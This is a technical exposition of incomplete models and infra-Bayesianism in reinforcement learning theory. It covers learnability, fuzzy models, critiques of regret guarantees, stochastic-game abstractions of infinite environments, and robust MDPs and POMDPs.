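Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, and scores a point for each correct prediction. It knows that every even-numbered bit is 0 and knows nothing about the others. Φ then contains every environment whose even bits are 0, including those whose odd bits depend on the agent's earlier predictions.

The agent should predict 0 on even bits, which gives it half of all the points. For any deterministic predictor, Φ contains an environment whose odd bits are always the opposite of what it predicts, so it can guarantee only 50% overall. A predictor that tosses a fair coin for each odd bit gets half of them right on average, whatever they are, so it guarantees 75% overall. No policy can guarantee more, because Φ also contains an environment whose odd bits are fair coin tosses.

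The figure of 75% depends on what the opponent knows about the coin. The opponent may know the policy and the results of all earlier tosses, but must choose each bit before seeing the toss the agent will use to predict it. If the opponent could see that toss first, the guarantee would fall to 50%. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time and the opponent knew this, it would be 70%.

Kosoy and Alex Appel (Diffractor) discuss this assumption in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent that is part of the world may not have a source of randomness that nothing else can read. They therefore consider only deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment. Any assumption about the generator's quality must then be part of the model. The agent can again guarantee 75% if the model includes the assumption that the generator is fair and unreadable,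 but only 50% if it includes no assumption about the generator.

Incomplete models also change the regret of an agent in an environment built to defeat it by rewarding whichever of two actions it is less likely to take. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that exactly one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 at each step, and that it could be either. The agent can then toss a coin and earn 1/2 per step. Its regret is now zero because no policy can guarantee more, although it earns no more than before.

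### Learning which models are true

Let H be a set of incomplete models. According to Kosoy's 2018 definition, H is learnable if there is a family of policies π*, one for each discount factor γ, such that for every Φ in H

max V(Φ, π) − V(Φ, π*) → 0 as γ → 1,

where the maximum is over all policies π. The first term is the most that an agent could guarantee if it knew Φ from the start, and the second is what the learner guarantees without knowing Φ. If each Φ contains a single environment, this is the ordinary definition of learnability. The two-button environments are therefore still unlearnable if they are separate hypotheses.

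For example, suppose H contains the rule that even-numbered bits are 0 and a second model that allows any sequence. The agent can predict 0 on even-numbered bits and toss a coin on odd-numbered ones. Once it sees an even-numbered bit that is 1, it tosses a coin on every bit. If the rule is true, the agent has no regret. Under the second model, no agent can guarantee more than 50% accuracy, and the opponent can leave the agent's total score at most half a point below that, by breaking the rule at the first even-numbered bit. Over a thousand predictions, the average regret is therefore at most 0.0005.

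If the true environment μ belongs to Φ, the agent's expected reward in μ is at least V(Φ, π*). The agent therefore earns at least the best guarantee for Φ, minus a regret that vanishes as γ approaches 1. This argument doesn't require the agent to be able to simulate μ. The odd bits may come from a supercomputer, a human being, another copy of the agent or a process that no computer can reproduce. The agent has to find a good policy for the rule, and the rule may take only a line to state.

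Realizability is therefore a weaker assumption here, but some model in H must still be true of the environment. If several are true, the agent earns at least the highest of their guarantees, minus the regret, but this can be less than it could guarantee by using them together. Suppose even bits are always 0 under one model, and odd bits are always 1 under another. Each model alone guarantees 75% accuracy. If both are true, the whole sequence is predictable, yet an agent can have no regret under either model and still score only 75%. For example, it could predict 0 on even bits and toss a coin on odd bits, switching to the second model only if an even bit turned out to be 1. To rule this out, H must also contain the intersection of the two models. Covering every combination of twenty such rules would take about a million models.

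Kosoy also defines an incomplete prior, which plays the role of a Bayesian prior. Let ζ be a probability distribution over H, so that ζ(Φ) is the weight of model Φ. Let μ(Φ) be the environment that the opponent would choose from Φ. The incomplete prior is the set

Φ_ζ = { Σ ζ(Φ)·μ(Φ) : μ(Φ) is in Φ for every Φ in H }.

Each environment in this set first picks a model at random according to ζ and then behaves like the environment the opponent chose from that model. Because the opponent chooses separately for each model, the value of a policy under Φ_ζ is the weighted average of its values under the individual models. In the example, if both models have weight 1/2, the learner's value is about ½·0.75 + ½·0.5 = 0.625.

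If H is countable and learnable and every model in it has positive weight, the policy with the highest value under Φ_ζ learns H. Its average regret is no higher than that of any other learner, so this average vanishes. The regret on each model then vanishes too, as with ordinary Bayesian regret.

### From forecasting to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy first proposed incomplete models as a solution to the grain of truth problem, which arises when agents try to model each other. Her essay *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage* treats a model as a set of constraints on the environment. It chooses policies by minimax regret, which compares a policy with the best one for each environment in the set and minimises the largest shortfall. *Minimax forecasting* maximises the worst-case reward instead, mainly because the mathematics is simpler, and considers only environments that the agent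 can't influence. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* suggests combining incomplete models with logical induction, which uses an internal betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Kosoy (2017) turned this last idea into a theorem about sequence prediction in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. For any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the set that is true. The true probabilities may be any member of a true model, and may depend on the forecasts.

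The forecast acts as the prices in a betting market. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next even bit is 0, and the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.7. A gambler who bets on the rule buys the ticket for 0.7 and gains 0.3. If the price stays below 0.99 for a thousand even bits, the gambler gains at least 10. Kosoy's forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers together make no net profit. Kosoy shows that this limits each gambler's profit, so the price must approach 1.

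The same method works for any incomplete model because the model is convex. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has a positive expected payoff under every distribution in the set. A gambler who makes such bets profits until the forecast approaches the set.

One of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing, and the model consists of only this fact. A forecast that always gives each reading a probability of 1/3 satisfies the model, even if the true probabilities are always 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Forecasts can therefore converge to a true model without converging to the true probabilities. The theorem also gives no convergence rate and doesn't cover actions or rewards.

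In 2020, Appel and Kosoy extended incomplete models to agents that act, in a theory they called infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis assigns every policy a set of probability distributions over histories. They prefer this to using a set of environments as the hypothesis, because different sets can be equivalent in practice. Suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, which produces 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1, changes nothing for an agent with a deterministic policy, because the third environment behaves like one of the other two.

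Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a newer introduction that is now recommended. It begins with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, and calls hypotheses built from them "crisp".

### Why updating each distribution separately goes wrong

Unless an agent chooses its whole policy before the first step and never revises it, it needs a way to update an incomplete model when it observes something. Applying Bayes' rule to each environment in the set, the obvious method, can make the agent abandon its own best plan, as Appel and Kosoy show with an example.

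A fair coin lands, and the agent sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". The incomplete model contains two environments and their mixtures:

- In Copy, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is best. If the agent also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees 0.5. If it says "heads" instead, it expects 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees 0.25. The best deterministic plan is therefore to always say "tails".

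Now suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves both possible and unchanged. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent between the answers, although it clearly preferred one when it made its plan.

The mistake is to ignore what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If the agent adds these amounts back and gives the current branch its original weight of 1/2, saying "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees 0.25.

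An agent that can toss a private coin does strictly worse if it updates each environment separately. Its best plan after heads is to say "heads" a quarter of the time, which guarantees 0.625 overall. If it updated separately, it would say "heads" half the time, which lowers the guarantee to 0.5.

For each environment, the corrected rule therefore stores the probability of what has happened so far and the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. That expected reward depends on what the agent would have done in those branches. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the rule is equivalent to an earlier one by Gilboa and Schmeidler, although Appel and Kosoy express it in different mathematical terms.

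### Models that are true to a degree

The corrected update adds a constant to the reward in each environment. Kosoy's 2018 programme also adds constants to rewards, but for a different purpose. A fuzzy model gives each environment μ a degree of membership φ(μ) between 0 and 1, with at least one environment at 1. The value of a policy π is

min [ U(μ, π) + 1 − φ(μ) ] over all environments μ.

An environment with full membership counts as it would in an ordinary incomplete model. If an environment has a membership of 0.9, the agent may earn 0.1 less there without lowering the value. An environment with a membership of 0 has no effect, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward plus 1 minus the membership is always at least 1.

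For example, let φ(μ) be the expected reward of some fixed policy π₀ in μ, assuming π₀ earns the full reward in at least one environment. The value of π₀ is then 1, the highest possible. An agent that learns this model must do almost as well as π₀ in every environment. But an agent can't learn all such models. In the two-button trap, doing as well as both "always press A" and "always press B" would require pressing the good button without knowing which one it is.

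In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb replaces probability distributions with "contributions", whose total may be less than 1. The missing probability adds no loss. For example, a contribution with a total of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.8 counts as a loss of 0.4, so it is less likely to determine the worst case than a probability distribution with the same average loss.

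### Aiming for the closest model instead

Agnostic learning instead keeps a hypothesis class of fully specified models and accepts that all of them may be false. The closer the true environment is to one of the models, the better the agent should do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes regret bounds that consist of a term growing more slowly than T plus a term proportional to d·T, where d is the distance between the true environment and the hypothesis class. Zanette and colleagues proved such a bound, but they measured distance between functions that predict future reward rather than between environments.

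If the distance is small, such a bound can be useful. Suppose the first term is √T and the second is 0.01·T. The second term is larger after 10,000 steps, and from then on the agent loses little more than 0.01 per step. However, more data does not reduce this loss.

In the even-bits example, the agnostic approach gives a weaker result than an incomplete model. Suppose the odd bits follow some complicated but fixed pattern, and the closest model in the class treats them as fair coin tosses. Under that model, every prediction of an odd bit is equally good, so an agent that had learned it might always predict 1 for those bits. It could then be wrong on every odd bit and score 50%. The incomplete model guarantees 75%, because it gives the agent a reason to randomise.

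Small errors can also add up when an agent plans ahead. A model with a 1% chance of being wrong at each step has a 63% chance of being wrong at least once in a hundred steps.

An agent can try to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class without a model or any assumption about the environment, but this can be much harder. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in reinforcement learning, discusses this goal. (The "incomplete" in the title does not refer to incomplete models.) The data required is often exponential in the length of an episode, for much the same reason as in the combination lock.

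Another drawback of the agnostic approach, as far as Kosoy can tell, is that the policy that is best on average under a prior need not satisfy an agnostic regret bound. In the ordinary theory, by contrast, this policy learns every member of a learnable class.

Her 2023 update proposes to fix this by turning each ordinary model ν into a fuzzy incomplete model. In the notation above, one can set φ(μ) = 1 − d(μ, ν), so that environments further from ν have lower membership. Suppose d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event under the same policy. Then changing the environment from ν to μ lowers the reward by at most d(μ, ν), so the value of a policy under the fuzzy model is its reward in ν. An agent that learns the fuzzy model therefore earns in μ at least the best possible reward in ν, minus d(μ, ν) and a vanishing regret.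 Incomplete priors work for fuzzy models too, so the policy that is best on average again learns the whole class if the class is learnable.

However, this only helps if the total variation distance is small, and over a long run it can be large even when the error at each step is small. Suppose every even bit is 0 under ν, but in fact each one has a 1% chance of being 1. A sequence of a thousand bits then breaks the rule at least once with a probability of 99.3%. The distance is therefore close to 1 and the guarantee is almost vacuous, although an agent that followed the rule would get 99% of the even bits right. A bound based on the average error per step would be more useful, but its proof would have to control how those errors add up.

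### How much can the agent still get wrong?

An incomplete model guarantees the agent a certain reward, but it doesn't require the agent to do better when the environment is more favorable than the worst case. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a critique published on the forum LessWrong, examines the consequences and concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak". It still considers infra-Bayesianism better equipped for general environments than classical learning theory.

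The critique begins by showing that an agent with almost no regret on an ordinary hypothesis class can still act badly in an environment outside it. Suppose one action is always better than the other, and the agent's hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the latest action. The agent takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and the better action forever after the first exception. In any bandit, the pattern breaks after at most 2.2 steps on average, so the agent has almost no regret on its whole class, but in an environment where the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever.

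A larger class of ordinary models has the same problem with other sequences. Finite POMDPs can describe the alternating sequence, but not the sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square greater than 1) and a 0 elsewhere. They all assign that sequence an extremely low probability, so an agent can do badly on it and still have low regret on the class.

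Incomplete models do better here, but only if they describe enough of the sequence. Suppose observation q has a loss of 1 and observation p has a loss of 0, while action a adds a loss of 0 and action b adds 0.1. The true environment produces q at square-free positions, about 60.8% of the total, and p elsewhere. Actions don't affect the observations, so the agent should always choose a.

Suppose the agent has learned a true rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows p. The rule allows q at two thirds of the positions, so the best guarantee is an average loss of 0.667. An agent that always chose b would have an average loss of 0.708, which violates this guarantee. The critique therefore treats this example as progress. But the guarantee allows the agent to choose b at up to 59% of positions, because the actual sequence is better than the worst one the rule permits.

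More detailed rules reduce this freedom. The table shows the result of adding the rules for multiples of 25 and 49, and how many states a model needs if it tracks the position by counting.

| Positions known to show p | States needed to count | Largest share of steps on which the agent may choose b |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 36 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 900 | 32% |
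| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 44,100 | 19% |

The critique illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand but has no model of the weather. If the weather is better than the worst case, the agent can touch the stove every day and still do better than its guarantee. Adding models which say that everything apart from the stove causes at most a certain average loss is an obvious remedy, but each model must specify the period for the average. If the period is fixed, good and bad weather may come in ever longer runs that break the limit. If the period is the agent's whole effective lifetime, the model depends on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. The critique shows why with a model in which the stove stops burning the agent after half its lifetime and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by wasting half its lifetime.

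Choosing the best policy under a prior doesn't always help either. Suppose the agent keeps receiving promises in Morse code of a large reward if it takes an action that lowers its reward for a while. When the large reward doesn't come, a new message arrives with an apology and another promise. If the prior gives a high weight to truthful messages and hardly any to false ones, the agent can go on obeying for a substantial part of its lifetime. This happens with both ordinary and incomplete models, although it requires a rather contrived prior.

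A prior that favours simple hypotheses might avoid this problem. Solomonoff induction is an uncomputable prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of it learns to predict even bits that are always 0, whatever the odd bits are, so ordinary Bayesian prediction can sometimes learn a partial rule without incomplete models. It is still an open question whether this also works when the even bits are only probably 0.

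In the comments, Kosoy argued that the agent may touch the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances without knowing what would happen. She also expects some priors to be both rich and practical to compute with, since relatively simple deep learning algorithms do well in many different areas. The critic answered that the agent in the example has already learned that the stove burns, so it is strange that good weather should remove the guarantee that it will keep away. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

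The critic is right about what the theorem guarantees. With the costs used above and no knowledge of the observations, the worst environment shows q at every step, so a policy that chooses b only after seeing p has the same guarantee as one that always chooses a. The first policy isn't exploring, because it keeps choosing b however much it has learned. Kosoy's reply describes how a sensible algorithm would behave, but guaranteeing that behavior would require a stronger theorem.

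Kosoy had described this problem in an earlier essay, *Subagent perfect minimax*, and suggested solving it by having the agent treat every history the model allows as having at least a tiny probability. Seeing p then has some weight, so a policy that wastes 0.1 afterwards is no longer optimal. This works if the agent knows the model and its actions don't affect the observations.

In her reply to the critique, Kosoy tried to extend the solution to learning agents by requiring them to converge to a policy that stays optimal when the model includes a little noise. She then withdrew the proposal because two incomplete models can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. Requiring convergence to such a policy for just one true, more specific model isn't enough either. For example, that model might include the rule that choosing b causes p to appear. Choosing b would then be sensible, since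 it incurs a loss of 0.1 but avoids a loss of 1.

If the agent knows that its actions don't affect the observations, always choosing a is the only policy that passes this test. But Kosoy suspects that the general requirement would then work only if the agent could randomise in a way the opponent can't observe. That would make it harder to model Newcomb's problem and similar cases, where the environment responds to a prediction of what the agent will do.

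Minimax regret, the decision rule Kosoy used at first, also rules out b if actions don't affect observations, because always choosing a is then the best policy for every possible sequence. But if b might prevent q, an agent that never tries it could be losing 0.9 more per step than necessary. Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because there is always some hypothesis under which doing so helps.

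## Turning an incomplete model into a finite game against an opponent

An incomplete model can contain infinitely many environments, so an agent can't find its guarantee by checking them one by one. A stochastic game can describe such a model with a finite table. The game is an MDP with a second player, the opponent, who decides whatever the model leaves open at each step. For example, a game with two states, "even" and "odd", can describe the rule that even-numbered bits are 0. The next bit is 0 in the even state, and the opponent picks it in the odd state.

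### Stochastic games and their value

The model comes from *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953). At each step, the game is in one of finitely many states, and the agent and the opponent each choose an action. The state and the two actions determine the agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the opponent tries to minimize it. If the opponent has only one action in every state, the game is an ordinary MDP.

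Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, shows that this keeps the total reward finite. If the game stops with probability at least s at each step and no reward is larger than M, the expected total is at most M/s. Discounting has the same effect as stopping with probability 1−γ at each step. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), a retrospective on Shapley's paper, he also proved that these games have an equilibrium in which both players' choices depend only on the current state. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic Games Have A Value*, proved that finite games that never end and have no discounting also have a value.

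The minimax value of a state is the most expected reward that the agent can guarantee from there, whatever the opponent does. Value iteration computes it by starting with V₀ = 0 in every state and repeating

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of min over b of [ (1−γ)·r(s,a,b) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a,b)·Vₙ(s′) ],

where a is the agent's action, b is the opponent's, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Because the iteration starts at 0 and rewards are never negative, every Vₙ is already a valid guarantee.

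This formula assumes that the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing its own. If it doesn't, the agent may do better by randomising. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is worth 30 to the agent if the opponent sees its action and 150 otherwise. The same two values arise in a simple game where action a earns 300 with probability p, action b earns 300 with probability 1−p, and the opponent picks p between 0.1 and 0.9. If the opponent sees the action first, it can reduce the chance of success to 0.1, so the agent gets 30 on average. If the agent instead chooses by a coin toss that the opponent can't see, it gets 150 on average for every p. The guarantees of 75% and 50% in the even-bits example differ for the same reason.

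### Credal sets as the opponent's options

Suppose an incomplete model is an MDP with a credal set C(s,a) for each state s and action a. It becomes a game if the opponent, having seen s and a, picks a distribution p from C(s,a), and chance then draws the next state from p. The value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ (1−γ)·r(s,a) + γ · min over p in C(s,a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ].

The sum is linear in p, so it reaches its minimum at some corner of the credal set. If every set has finitely many corners, the opponent needs only finitely many actions.

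Suppose a robot is trying to open a jammed door. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot earns 1 per step once it is through. Let γ = 0.9. Being through the door is worth 1, more than being outside, so the opponent always picks 0.5. If value iteration starts from 0 outside the door and 1 inside, the value outside rises to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.74 in the first three rounds and approaches 0.82. If every attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, the value would be 0.89, but the robot is guaranteed only about 0.82.

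### Cutting an infinite state space into cells

Kosoy's 2018 programme uses such games to approximate environments with infinitely many states. Her construction takes a sentence, and one way to carry it out is as follows:

1. Write the environment as an MDP with exact state x. For a POMDP, x is the belief state.
2. Divide the possible values of x into finitely many cells. Each cell is one state of the game.
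3. The agent sees the current cell and chooses an action.
4. The opponent picks any exact state in that cell. This state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next exact state, as in the original MDP.
5. Chance draws the next exact state, but the game keeps only its cell. Go back to step 3.

Kosoy has the opponent choose at each transition, before the agent's next action. Letting the opponent choose after the action, as we do here, can only lower the guarantee.

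The value V of this game is a lower bound on what the agent can get in the original environment. The opponent could always pick the true state, and the game would then run exactly like the original environment. A policy that earns at least V against every opponent therefore also earns at least V in that environment. The agent can carry out this policy even if it only sees the cell.

The bound can be exact or useless, depending on how the cells are chosen. Suppose a battery's charge x lies between 0 and 1 and rises by 0.1 per step until it is full. The agent earns 1 per step while x is at least 0.9. Reaching 0.9 from empty takes nine steps, so with γ = 0.9 the true value is 0.9⁹, or 0.387. The table shows the game's guaranteed value from the bottom cell for different cell widths.

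| Width of a cell | Number of cells | Steps until reward is certain | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | never | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.387 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 15 | 0.206 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 9 | 0.387 |

With ten cells, one step of charging moves every state into the next cell, so the opponent can't delay the agent. With two cells, a step from 0 raises the charge x only to 0.1, which is still in the lower cell, and the opponent returns it to 0 every time. The same happens with any cells wider than 0.1, because one step from the bottom of a cell doesn't reach the next one.

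Narrower cells, of width 0.06, give a worse guarantee than cells of width 0.1. A step from the bottom of one of these narrower cells covers one and two-thirds cells, but the opponent always moves the agent back to the bottom of the cell it lands in. The agent advances only one cell per step and needs fifteen steps.

A poor guarantee can also lead to a poor decision. Suppose the agent can at any time do a small job that gives a reward of 0.1 per step but doesn't charge the battery. In the game with two cells, charging guarantees no reward, so the agent does the small job forever and gets 0.1 instead of 0.387.

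The size of the cells has to fit the length of an action, so the agent needs fewer cells if the opponent moves less often. If one action means "charge for five steps" and the opponent picks a new x only between actions, three cells with boundaries at 0.45 and 0.9 are enough. Five steps take the battery from 0 to at least 0.5, and even if the opponent resets it to 0.45, five more take it to 0.95. The agent therefore needs at most ten steps, one more than the true number.

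### How much the agent loses by using cells

Petrik and Subramanian (2014), in *RAAM*, analyse a similar construction for reinforcement learning. Their opponent chooses how much weight each original state has within its cell, and the agent must use the same action throughout a cell. Let ε be half the largest difference between the values of two states in the same cell, under the best policy of this kind. They prove that the policy computed from the game loses at most

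2ε/(1−γ)

compared with that best policy. If the weights are fixed in advance, as in ordinary methods that merge states, the corresponding bound is 4γε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, the opponent reduces the factor in front of ε from 39,600 to 200. The reason is that it lowers the apparent reward of policies whose value the cells represent badly, so the agent is less likely to choose one.

The bound explains the results for the battery. With cells of width 0.1 or 0.05, all states in a cell are the same number of steps from the reward, so ε is 0. With width 0.06, some cells contain both states that are eight steps from the reward and states that are nine steps from it.

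A factor of 200 still requires many cells. To limit the loss to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the values within a cell must differ by no more than 0.001. If the value rises evenly from 0 to 1 along one coordinate, this takes a thousand cells, and three such coordinates take about a billion. The bound also leaves out the loss from using one action per cell when the exact states call for different ones.

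Grouping states by value would be ideal, but the values are unknown until the MDP is solved. *Magnifying Lens Abstraction for Stochastic Games with Discounted and Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) therefore alternates between computing values and refining the groups. It groups states by value alone, even if their transitions are very different.

### Can finite games replace infinite models?

Kosoy suggests that incomplete models might justify the finite models that most regret bounds require, since a finite game can be true of physical reality even if reality is not a finite MDP. If so, infinite MDPs and POMDPs might become redundant as hypotheses.

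The radio channel that never switches, with its 80% accurate sensor, supports this. The agent may take any number of readings before it reports whether the channel is clear. Suppose the cells divide the agent's belief that the channel is clear into four equal intervals. However many "clear" readings the agent gets, the opponent can set this belief back to 0.75 just before the report, so the guarantee is 75%.

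Adding two more boundaries, at 0.1 and 0.9, raises the guarantee to 90%. From a belief of 0.5, one "clear" reading leads to 0.8, which the opponent can lower only to 0.75. A second leads to 0.92, and the agent reports. The same works in the other direction, and the sensor eventually produces two matching readings in a row, whatever the opponent does. In the real environment, this is the earlier policy of waiting until one answer is two readings ahead, which is right 94% of the time. The six-cell game therefore replaces an infinite belief MDP with a guarantee four percentage points below the policy's actual accuracy.

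But this worked because the agent could compute its belief. An agent that doesn't know the POMDP's probabilities could instead use cells made from its last few observations, but then the opponent can change any fact the agent saw earlier. The robot that reads a door code at the start of a long journey would lose its guarantee as soon as the code was no longer among those observations, because the opponent could then pick a different code.

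In some POMDPs, old information doesn't matter, and a finite model is enough without an opponent. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) builds a finite MDP for hidden-state environments in which the agent observes nothing. The construction requires every long enough sequence of actions to bring any two starting beliefs closer together. With S hidden states, "long enough" can mean up to (3^S − 2^(S+1) + 1)/2 steps, or 28,501 for ten states.

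Finite games don't make infinite models unnecessary in general, because they can need a huge number of cells, and choosing the cells well usually requires the infinite model. They are most useful when nobody has a true infinite model. The rule that each step of charging raises the battery's charge by at least one band is easy to state, and it can hold even when the battery's chemistry is far too complicated to write down. The agent then has to discover which rules of this kind hold, and this is a problem of learning an unknown game.

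### The same construction in program verification

Computer scientists who verify programs and protocols have used almost the same games for two decades. They describe a system as an MDP and compute, for example, the highest probability that it reaches an error state. The MDP's choices represent events that the designers don't control, such as the order in which messages arrive. Realistic systems have too many states to check directly, so Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proposed grouping the states and treating the result as a game (*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*).

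Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, developed the method further. In their game, one player picks an exact state in the current cell, and the other sees that state and picks one of the options available in it.

This matters when the best action differs within a cell. Suppose a cell contains two rooms, one with its exit on the left and the other with its exit on the right. An agent that sees only the cell can't guarantee that it will ever leave, because the opponent always picks the room where its action is wrong. A player who sees the room leaves at once. If the real agent can see which room it is in, both games give valid lower bounds, and the game where the player sees the room gives the higher one. But an agent can follow that game's policy only if it sees the exact state.

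The verifiers also compute an upper bound, by letting the player who picks the exact state help the other player. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that the true value lies between the two bounds. In the battery example with two cells, a helper moves x to just below 0.5 at the first step and to 0.9 at the second, so the bounds are 0 and 0.9. With ten cells, both bounds are 0.387. The gap between the bounds shows how good the cells are, and computing it doesn't require solving the original MDP.

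Keeping the two players separate can tighten the bounds. In one small example, the lowest probability of reaching a target is 0.15, and the game bounds it between 0 and 0.5. If a single player made both kinds of choice, the bounds would be 0 and 1, which hold for any probability.

If the gap between the bounds is too wide, a program can split some of the cells and recompute the bounds. *MeGARA* (2014), which applies the method to continuous-time systems, uses the fact that the bounds can differ only if the choices behind them differ in at least one cell. In the lower half of the battery, the hostile player picks 0 and the helper picks a value near 0.5, so that cell is a candidate for splitting. Kattenbelt and colleagues also prove that a finer partition is never worse, as long as each new cell lies inside an old one. Cells of width 0.05 fit inside those of width 0.1, but cells of width 0.06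 don't, so the higher number of steps in the table doesn't contradict the theorem.

One test case was Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device choose its own address when it joins a network. With eight other devices and 64 addresses, the MDP has 838,905 states and the game has 881. The true maximum expected time to get an address is 8.23 seconds, and the game gives a lower bound of 8.12 seconds and an upper bound of 8.30. The size of the game doesn't depend on the number of addresses and grows only linearly with the number of devices.

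Verifiers usually work without discounting, which makes upper bounds harder to compute. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) illustrates the problem using two states whose values depend on each other. If both start with an upper bound of 1, each can keep the other at 1 forever, even if the true probability of reaching the target is lower. Lower bounds don't have this problem, because value iteration approaches the true value from below.

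Kattenbelt and Huth's *Abstraction Framework for Markov Decision Processes and PCTL via Games* sets out requirements for finite games that stand in for very large or infinite MDPs. Researchers still use the basic construction. For example, *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds action labels so that the game also yields a policy. A verifier can compute what each cell contains from the complete MDP, but a learning agent has to work this out from experience.

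### When the opponent's choices are linked

Value iteration lets the opponent choose separately for each state-action pair. This is correct only if the choice for one pair doesn't restrict the choices for the others, which means the set of possible models must be a product of separate sets, one for each pair. For robust MDPs, which are MDPs with a set of possible transition probabilities, this condition is called (s,a)-rectangularity. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows links between the choices for different actions in the same state, but not between states.

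Iyengar, as well as Nilim and El Ghaoui, published early analyses of robust MDPs in 2005. Bovy and colleagues describe Iyengar's result that the value is the same whether the opponent must choose the same transition probabilities each time a state and action recur or can change them. This holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets with either a finite horizon or discounting. The agent's best policy then depends only on the current state, so the opponent gains nothing by changing its choice.

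Many real uncertainties aren't rectangular. Suppose a robot must pass two gates that open with probabilities p and 1−p, where p is an unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot's chance of passing both is p(1−p), which is at least 0.09. If the opponent may choose separately at each gate, it gives both a probability of 0.1, and the guarantee falls to 0.01. Treating the set as rectangular still gives a valid lower bound, since it only adds options for the opponent, but here the bound is one ninth of the true minimum.

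The cell construction has the same drawback. The battery's real charge at one step determines its charge at the next, but the opponent may pick a new value at each step. If the opponent could pick only the starting charge and the battery then followed its own dynamics, using two cells would cause no problem.

Keeping such links can make the guarantee take too long to compute, even if the agent has no choices to make. One example uses a logical formula made of many clauses such as "A or B or not C". A clause is picked at random, and the agent earns 1 if it is false. The opponent sets the probability that each letter is true, and must use the same probabilities for every clause. The agent's expected reward is linear in each probability, so the opponent can restrict itself to probabilities of 0 and 1. It can hold the agent's expected reward to 0 exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies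 the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. If the opponent could choose new probabilities for each clause, it would make every clause true.

Petrik and Subramanian report a similar trade-off for merging states. Their method is the rectangular case of an earlier one that has comparable guarantees but leads to NP-hard problems in general. An engineer planning with linked uncertainties can therefore either accept a lower guarantee or risk a computation that doesn't finish. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave a standard treatment of rectangularity and its computational consequences in 2013.

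### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP has hidden states as well as uncertain probabilities. Bovy and colleagues show that two assumptions that make no difference in rectangular MDPs do matter here. One is whether the opponent's choices stay fixed, which they call stickiness. They illustrate it with a delivery drone:

- A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that never changes, so the opponent chooses once.
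- Wind makes the probability vary, so the opponent chooses again at each step.
- A city tries out different places for the monitors that watch its no-fly zones and then settles on one, so the opponent's choice becomes fixed partway through.

In one of their examples, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if the opponent's choices are fixed but only 65½ if they can change, even though the uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular. Iyengar's argument fails here because an agent that can't see the state has to use its memory. The opponent can then gain by making its choice depend on what happened earlier.

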